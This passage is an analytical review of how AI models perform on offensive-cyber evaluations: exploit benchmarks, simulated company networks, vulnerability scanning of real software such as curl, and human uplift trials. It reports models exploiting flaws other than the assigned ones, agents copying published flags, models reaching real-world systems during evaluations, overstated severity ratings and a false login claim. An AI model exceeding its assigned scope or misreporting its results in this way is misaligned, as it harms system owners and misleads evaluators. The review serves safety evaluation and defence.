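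Models can also score low because they refuse tasks, are blocked by filters, or stop early. In the ExploitGym runs, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the researchers had arranged for access without the companies' usual filters. With OpenAI's filters switched on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 had solved 15. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited, and it averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. That looks more like a change in behavior than a loss of skill. A score lowered by refusals or filters accurately measures what an ordinary customer can get from the model, but it would understate what a thief with a copy of the model or an insider with unfiltered access could get.

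These errors affect different tests, so they do not cancel out. A score on an old public exercise with web access and no audit is more likely to be too high. A score on a new and difficult benchmark with protections on, one attempt and a two-hour limit is more likely to be too low, because the model has less to copy and can more easily run out of time or attempts.

### Where the likeness to feature-space studies ends

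A feature-space study counts a changed label as success, and an exercise counts a crash or a string. Both are stand-ins for what matters, and a system can achieve them in a way nobody intended. An agent that has downloaded a flag this way is in much the same position as an attacker who has a benign-looking feature vector but no program with those features.

Unlike a feature vector, a working exploit already exists as a real object, so nobody has to work backwards from numbers to build it, and no side-effect features can spoil the result. The rejected ExploitGym runs illustrate this. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but got credit for only 157, because in the other 69 runs it had not used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 lost 90 of its 210 flags for the same reason. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. These runs failed under the rules, but in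 each of them the agent had run unauthorized code on a real version of real software, which is valuable to an attacker in a way that an impossible feature vector is not.

An exploit that works in a test may still fail on somebody's actual computer, where the software may be up to date and the protections are on. Researchers can check much of this by restoring the conditions that the test left out. GPT-5.4 once turned a V8 fault that crashed only a special debugging build into an exploit that took control of the normal version. When Wang and colleagues then switched the standard protections back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its code.

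## Attacks on simulated company networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine, but the data worth stealing is often on another machine. Cyber ranges test whether an AI agent can get from the first machine to the second. Most steps depend on earlier ones, and an agent that makes a mistake has to notice it and find another route.

### Why recovery matters so much

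Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and an agent completes each of them 95% of the time. If the first failure ends the attack, the agent finishes with probability 0.95³² ≈ 0.19. If the agent can instead notice a failure and retry the step once, each step fails with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the agent finishes with probability 0.9975³² ≈ 0.92. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a failed try does no lasting damage.

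So an agent with the same skill at single steps could finish 19% or 92% of its attacks, depending on whether it can recover from failed steps. It is hard to tell from scores on single exercises whether an agent can do this.

### Steps completed and attacks finished

The AI Security Institute's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that a person would take 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as forming nine milestones, with sensitive data in a protected database as the final objective. An evaluator can report the average number of steps an agent completes or how often it completes all 32.

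In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average considerably. They account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged only about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

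Counting steps is still useful because it shows progress long before any model finishes the attack. But the steps are not equally hard, and completing 22 of 32 does not mean doing 69% of the damage. Counting also requires a known route through the network, and the builders of The Last Ones had planted one.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The first version had finished it in 3 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals, about 11% to 60% for 3 successes and about 31% to 83% for 6, overlap, so chance could explain the improvement. The results on the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, were better evidence of progress. The first version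 had never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Results from other ranges in the same period were less dramatic. For *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight networks with a total of 156 internal machines and gave credit for individual tasks. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own agent software, completed 31.7% of the tasks that follow an initial break-in, or 46.3% with detailed hints. Results varied between runs, and agents often failed partway through a chain of steps.

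### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the institute (AISI) published results from a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Its protections include a separate workstation for administrators and software that automatically guards individual machines. The builders did not deliberately add a way in. A model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without any advice on how to do it.

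As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, two of the three models tested succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes, which is the time behind headlines such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The typical run took about three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to coverage that compared the five hours with the five months people spent building the range, because attacking a network is a different task from building one.

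Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 76% on this network, but repeated runs on one network are weak evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

Leaked answers, which inflate some exercise scores, are unlikely to explain this result. Zero Energy was new, the models had no internet access, and AISI watched them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Older practice networks don't offer the same assurance. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents captured 19 of 27 flags on a commercial practice network, but it had found published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags.

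The models probably differ less than the table suggests. Scoring a single network as solved or unsolved can make a moderate difference in skill appear as 0% against 100%, and AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on a separate set of multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large gain, but GPT-6 Astra still failed about two times in five.

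### What a missing defender is worth

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. This makes the attacker's result look better than it would on a monitored network. In the 32-step example, if a defender ends the attack at the first mistake, the agent gets no second tries and its chance of finishing falls from 92% back to 19%.

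Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of AI defenders by running the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, with and without them in one-hour sessions. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

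They repeated the comparison on two professional ranges, with no time limit. On a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company network, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its undefended speed. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker on that network ten times faster but made serious mistakes, such as locking itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

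The paper's summary gives attacker success under defence as 0–55%. That range excludes defenders that guarded only one machine, where the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. Partial defence helped very little when the attacker could enter through an identical neighbouring machine.

The zeros also need some discounting. On the 30-machine network, the defenders covering every machine won by making all the servers unreachable, which would also have stopped employees and customers from using them. The defenders had administrator access everywhere, and on the professional ranges they started 30 minutes before the attacker. Several of the researchers work for a security firm or the company that supplied the professional ranges, so they had a commercial interest in showing that ranges need AI defenders.

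Real companies can't give a defending agent this much freedom. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The experiment shows that an active defender can make an enormous difference, but it is a poor guide to how much one would help an ordinary company, particularly against the Astra models, which are much stronger than Opus 4.6.

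### Which way the other limits push

The tests did not penalise models for triggering alerts, which also makes the attacker look more capable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the NCSC described AI attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect, and Liu and colleagues saw agents walk into honeypots, decoy machines set up to expose intruders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a team that noticed it early would have had most of a day to respond. However, the models were told only to reach the goal, so their noisy runs do not show that they would be just as noisy if a user told them to avoid detection.

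The models' safeguards were off, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions, but not what the models themselves can do. The result also matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. *Sovereign by necessity?* had concluded in August that autonomous attacks on weakly defended networks were no longer limited to a few closed models.

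*The models started further inside the network than AISI intended.* A configuration mistake let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, though they still had no login details. The result therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how well they would do starting from the internet. It is much closer to the right test for an attacker who has already taken over an employee's laptop. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

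*The network was smaller than most companies' networks.* This could have made the attack easier or harder than one on a real company. A smaller network leaves less to search, and in the hour-long undefended tests Opus 4.6 took every flag on the four small and medium networks but only 20 of 30 on the 30-machine one. But a large company also has more ways in. Zero Energy had no real employees to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real organisation. It also had no cloud services, so the test could not measure how they change the problem.

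Some smaller limits also favoured the attacker. Zorz notes that AISI switched off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. However, a bigger budget, better agent software or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' ability on this range, since they might do better with more resources. But the 12 out of 12 does not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because several of the limits above made this network easier to attack.

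### The NCSC's reading and a more cautious one

The NCSC responded on the same day with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report on the post, quotes the NCSC as calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially ones that do not meet the NCSC's own security standards. The NCSC added that such attacks would likely be detectable, and that the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

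AISI did not test whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. On a cautious reading, the result shows only that two models can take control of one small, unmonitored network from a favourable starting position.

Both readings are defensible, and they mostly apply to different targets. The NCSC was mainly concerned with networks that are easier to attack than Zero Energy. A model that can defeat a hardened but unmonitored network will probably also defeat some badly maintained, unmonitored ones, and many small companies have no security team. The cautious reading is stronger for a bank with staff monitoring its network all night, because the range provides evidence about only part of an attack on such a target.

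The same gap complicates OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level for cyber capability, if it meets either of two conditions. One is that the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. AISI said that the Zero Energy result supported this rating. It does if "hardened" means well configured, but if the word also implies a team that fights back, nobody has yet shown such attacks on AISI's ranges.

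### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, published a competing measure in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks 18 American and Chinese models on a Cyber Weapon Index. The index averages two scores. The first is for finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs without the source code. The second measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an attack on a company-style network, with and without login details to start from. Booz Allen took the second score from network and machine logs, so a model got no credit for merely claiming to have broken in.

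Claude Mythos came first with an average score of 80, based on 74 for finding vulnerabilities and 86 for progress through an attack. Booz Allen said it was the only model that could carry out the full sequence, but also reported that four models reached full control of the network and 17 of the 18 got in. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found the charts confusing for this reason and concluded that full marks probably require a model to succeed reliably. On that reading, "only one of 18" describes reliability, which offers a company little reassurance because a single successful attack can harm it.

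Sanabria, who writes about security for defenders, liked the test's simplicity and thought its Windows-based network was a fair match for those of many real victims. His main complaint was that Booz Allen gave no costs, because even a five-figure bill might deter criminals. Zero Energy has since weakened that objection, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on a hardened network cost $168. The method did not make clear whether security controls or defenders tried to stop the attacks, and Sanabria assumed that none did. Booz Allen did collect intrusion detection records for scoring, but these do not show that anything interrupted the attacks.

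The ranking did not last long. According to Sanabria, a second model, GPT-6 Astra, also earned full marks for the attack sequence within a week. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reported that cheap software connecting a model to its tools closed the gap with Claude Mythos. Booz Allen itself argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, which is a good reason to be suspicious of a ranking of models alone.

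Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells cyber services, and in its report it urges the United States to speed up work on AI for both attack and defence to achieve what it calls "overmatch". This interest does not make the measurements wrong, and AISI's results are broadly consistent with them, but it is a reason to rely more on the logged results than on the name "weapon index" or the urgency of the recommendations.

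### How quickly the April caveats aged

When AISI published the Mythos Preview results in April, it warned that it was not certain whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Less than eight months later, some of the conditions behind that warning had changed.

| Condition | The Last Ones, April | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the network | Weak | Hardened, after expert review |
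| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Automatic defences | None | Present, with some protections off |
| People or agents responding | None | None |
| Cost of setting off an alert | None | No team to act on it |

In April, AISI warned that its ranges did not test whether AI could successfully attack hardened networks. That is much weaker reassurance than a failed attempt, and anyone who took it to mean that such networks were beyond AI was wrong by December at the latest. Even failed attempts were not reliable evidence for long, since a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower about a month after the first version got stuck there. Zero Energy was also solved much sooner than AISI's range builders had expected.

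The April question about Mythos Preview is technically still open, because AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. The last two rows of the table have hardly changed either. In April the institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, has no one responding to incidents.

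## Results on real software and live networks

Real software, unlike a cyber range, has flaws that nobody planted, and its maintainers can check a tester's report independently. They decide whether the reported flaw is real and release a fix. An agent cannot fake their decision as it can fake solving a challenge by looking up the flag. However, the decision comes slowly, and competent reviewers disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

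### The jump in April and May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies and some other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Epoch AI, whose benchmark index had shown a clear jump in exploit building, looked for a similar jump in flaw discovery, using public vulnerability records (CVEs) from 21 notable organisations in the programme. The number of flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. The true figures were probably higher, because flaws often enter the public record some time after they are discovered.

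These records don't show how much better the new model is, because spending rose at the same time. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of model use through Glasswing, and OpenAI began a similar effort called Daybreak. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 spent, a company that raises its budget from $100,000 to $362,000 will find 262% more flaws with the same model, provided the easy ones don't run out. Separating the two causes would require running an old and a new model over the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI therefore left open how much Mythos Preview had improved discovery. It also cited a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so that claim is weaker evidence than it may seem.

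Security fixes in the Firefox browser allow a rough comparison of how much new search software and a newer model each contributed. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, gives a baseline of about 25 fixes a month in 2025. The number rose to about 65 in February and March, when Firefox's developers had the new software and the older Claude Opus 4.6, and to 423 in April. Wiblin estimates that Mythos Preview accounted for about 234 of the April fixes, and concludes that the software and the model both mattered a great deal. That seems likely, but the figures do not control for money or staff time.

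The confound matters for ranking models but much less for someone who runs the affected software, because the flaws were real whether a better model or a bigger budget led to their discovery, and attackers can raise their budgets too.

### What curl's maintainers made of the reports

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world. In blog posts that include *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recounts that earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities.

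In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty further bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing", but stressed that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

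Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could find there, but that did not mean little remained to find. In late August, Stenberg posted that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE then ran its own system and had 29 reports by the next day, and the work led to six CVEs within days.

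Fort was writing for the company that sells the tool, but the maintainers' records support the broader point. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person had found in curl. The project published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release alone. An empty list from one tool may therefore reflect the limits of the search, as a failed search over real malware files may. The comparison does not rank the tools fairly, though, because AISLE also had skilled people working on its findings.

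A larger test came in November, after curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. The service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

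The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the weakness it warned about.

The scanner correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but correctly identified a vulnerability in only 5 (11%). Both figures describe the same email, so a "true positive rate" means little without saying whether a positive is any bug or only a vulnerability. The 11% slightly understates the scanner's accuracy, because curl had recently raised its threshold for classifying a bug as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg adds that the bugs AI tools find are often ones no user has run into.

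Even accurate reports take time to check. By late spring curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. Since 26 October the project has asked people to submit reports of less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this as part of a "survival strategy" for overloaded maintainers.

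### Thousands of findings and few fixes

Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software, which had covered more than 1,000 projects by May. Its public dashboard of the results showed these figures on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
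| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

A linked ledger lists individual findings. Patrick Garrity reviewed it for the security company VulnCheck and was unimpressed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

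The count of 217 understates the number of fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard, points to the dashboard's 629 patched findings, which include the 217. VulnCheck reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count rose by 208, from the 421 patched findings that Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

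Still, 629 is only 12% of the reported findings. The other 88% are not necessarily false, since many are recent. In the September review, Garrity counted 2,096 findings that had been reported but not marked as fixed, so more than half of the 4,866 joined that list in the following two months. Fixing a flaw properly also takes skilled work, even with AI. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or changed how the program behaved, and few of their patches were fully correct.

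The backlog also doesn't show that the unfixed findings are real vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those, but they concentrated on the findings that looked most serious, so the same rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably decline to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault is therefore too generous in describing the findings in the ledger as "validated".

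The ledger also lists some flaws more than once, and it labels a finding "duplicate" when it matches another of Anthropic's own. About 23% of entries carry that label, which suggests that the 37,966 candidates include many repeats too. VulnCheck noticed that duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600 and mistook this for a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Garrity has better evidence for that concern. By September, 18 of the published findings had turned out to be flaws that somebody patched before Anthropic reported them.

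Claude also tended to overstate how serious the flaws were. Of the findings that both it and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Claude's ratings were too high to use without checking, though Mythos Preview may be better than earlier models at assessing severity, as Epoch AI judged in June.

The firmest conclusion from the backlog is that human capacity now limits the work more than the search does. In October, Anthropic had about 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The publication KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This figure is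 self-reported, but it is consistent with the view that careful checking makes a fix more likely.

The public count also leaves out much of Glasswing's work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

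Even after a patch is released, the vulnerability it fixes may remain on most computers. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper, cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations that run industrial equipment installed patches at least once a month. When a vulnerability goes unfixed for months, users are exposed to anyone else who discovers it.

### From a flaw to an attack

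A maintainer's fix confirms that a problem existed, but not that an attacker could have used it, as the 36 ordinary bugs in curl illustrate. Even a working exploit may depend on conditions that rarely occur. One flaw fixed in curl's October release could let an attacker run code on a victim's machine, but only after "a long series of bad luck" (Stenberg, 2026, in the newsletter *Daniel's week*).

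Mythos Preview also led in building exploits for real software. Wiblin cites Anthropic's figures for one version of Firefox, where Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. This skill also helps with finding flaws, since a working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thought this partly explained why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms.

Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit. Rating each flaw separately as low severity could therefore understate the risk.

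Using an exploit against a defended target is harder still. In April Wiblin described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", but he later withdrew the claim. He had reasoned that the model found serious flaws in every major browser and operating system tried, much as the best state hacking groups do, and that those groups can get into almost any ordinary device. He came to think that a model might find flaws in all these systems without being able to combine enough of them to break in. For example, only the most capable state-level attackers had shown that they could break into an iPhone remotely this way.

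By November, attackers were known to have exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as evidence against the model being dangerous. But Anthropic reports flaws so that maintainers can fix them before attackers use them, and the number would also be low if that worked. The figure therefore does not show how useful the flaws would have been to an attacker who found them first.

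### Agents and professionals on a university network

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find. The most detailed public comparison of these testers with AI agents is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The comparison used the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Seven of the sections were reachable from the public internet.

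The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and gave each of them a student-level account and up to ten hours of active testing over four days. They gave the same task to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, their own system, in which a supervising model directs several others and a separate component checks findings before submission. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other using a mixture of models from several companies, and counted only its first ten hours. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty, and earned more if the tester had exploited the flaw.

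| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its ranking does not depend much on the unusual scoring. But Lin and colleagues ran each version only once and acknowledge that the samples were too small for statistical tests. The top professional had also done a lot of preparation before the official start.

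The study's summary mentions second place and a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the ranking and the $18 cost belong to different versions of the AI system. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version beat five of the ten professionals, and only 6 of its 11 findings were valid. Neither price includes the time of the researcher who watched every session, ready to stop it, or of the university staff who monitored the network.

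False positives were a weakness of the agents. Of the professionals' 71 findings, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 15 of 22 (68%) for the two versions of ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the system had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. Its difficulty with graphical interfaces also made it miss a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. However, both versions exploited an old server that every professional missed. The professionals missed it because modern browsers would not open its page, but ARTEMIS did not need a browser.

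Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each one at least once, which suggests that it was worse at detecting weaknesses than at exploiting them.

The study also allows a rare comparison between an exercise and a live network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench tasks and the simpler CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, with the same model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. The choice of agent software, which made almost no difference on short puzzles, apparently mattered much more when an agent had to keep track of thousands of machines for hours. An evaluator with only the Cybench scores would have had no reason to expect the larger gap.

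The network was real and had ordinary protections, including firewalls and regular patching, so the results are evidence that agents can find and exploit flaws that nobody planted for them. They are much weaker evidence about targets where staff actively block attacks, because the university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. However, the time limit put the agents at a disadvantage, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The models are also old, so agents would probably do better if the study were repeated with current ones.

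Later evidence from companies is less detailed. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The company's own estimate of effort is hard to assess without figures for false positives or a comparison group of professionals doing the same work.

Some attacks on live systems were unintended results of security evaluations. Martin reports that during evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, in most cases by basic means. These attacks were clearly realizable, because the models carried them out on real systems. But basic methods work best where security is weak, so the incidents are poor evidence of what the same models could do against a well-defended company.

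## Experiments on how much AI helps human attackers

Researchers measure uplift by having people attempt the same task with and without AI. Uplift is the outcome with AI minus the outcome with the best other tools, for a stated group of people, task and time limit. The people without AI still need a search engine and ordinary hacking software. Otherwise, the measured uplift will include help that those tools could have provided.

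### What to subtract

Suppose novices and experts each have eight hours to break into a practice server, with these invented results.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Experts | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

The experts would mostly have succeeded without the AI, but the assisted scores alone make it look as if the AI helped them most. The agent's own score doesn't show how much it helps people either. If it breaks in 60% of the time by itself, the novices are using it badly. Its explanations could account for the novices' whole gain even if it never breaks in by itself.

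Small gains are also hard to detect. A study would need about 62 novices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' gain at the usual 5% significance level, and about 900 experts per group to do the same for the experts' gain. If a trial with a few dozen experts finds "no significant uplift", that is therefore almost no evidence against a five-point gain.

The difference can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

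### Meta's experiment in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested how much Meta's Llama 3 405B helped 62 employee volunteers attack practice targets. Half were experts in offensive security and half had other technical jobs. Each spent an hour attacking one target without a language model, then an hour attacking another of similar difficulty with Llama as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges.

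With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The novices also spent about nine minutes less on each phase with the model, though none finished a whole attack in either hour. Wan and colleagues called the uplift "negligible" but acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects. A 22% gain would matter if it were real, so the uplift for novices is better described as unknown.

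Another problem is that everyone used Llama in the second hour. They had already had an hour's practice, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Some were also running late for meetings, and hurrying would have the opposite effect. The researchers could have separated these effects from the model's by giving it to half the participants in the first hour.

### The RAND trial and the agents that followed

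Aguirre and colleagues ran a larger trial at RAND, a US research institute, for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks. Half could use chatbots from leading companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The estimates were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so the measured uplift there had to be close to zero even if the chatbots had helped with some steps.

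The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so it would understate how much time AI saved other novices if AI helped some weaker ones to finish slowly.

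Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured help from models with safeguards on, and an attacker using a model without them might gain more.

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, its results no longer described the best available tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, on the same challenges, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers did little besides deal with stalled processes.

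The follow-up did not measure uplift, because no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, which is plausible but still needs testing on beginners. One model also used progress that another model had left on a target, so at least one challenge may have been easier than intended. These doubts are small compared with the change in results since the trial, in which people with chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

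### Forty testers on one network

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of large uplift from agents. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours on an identical practice network and could reach only its outermost part at the start. The researchers scored each valid finding by its severity, and also ran the agent once by itself.

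| Result | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
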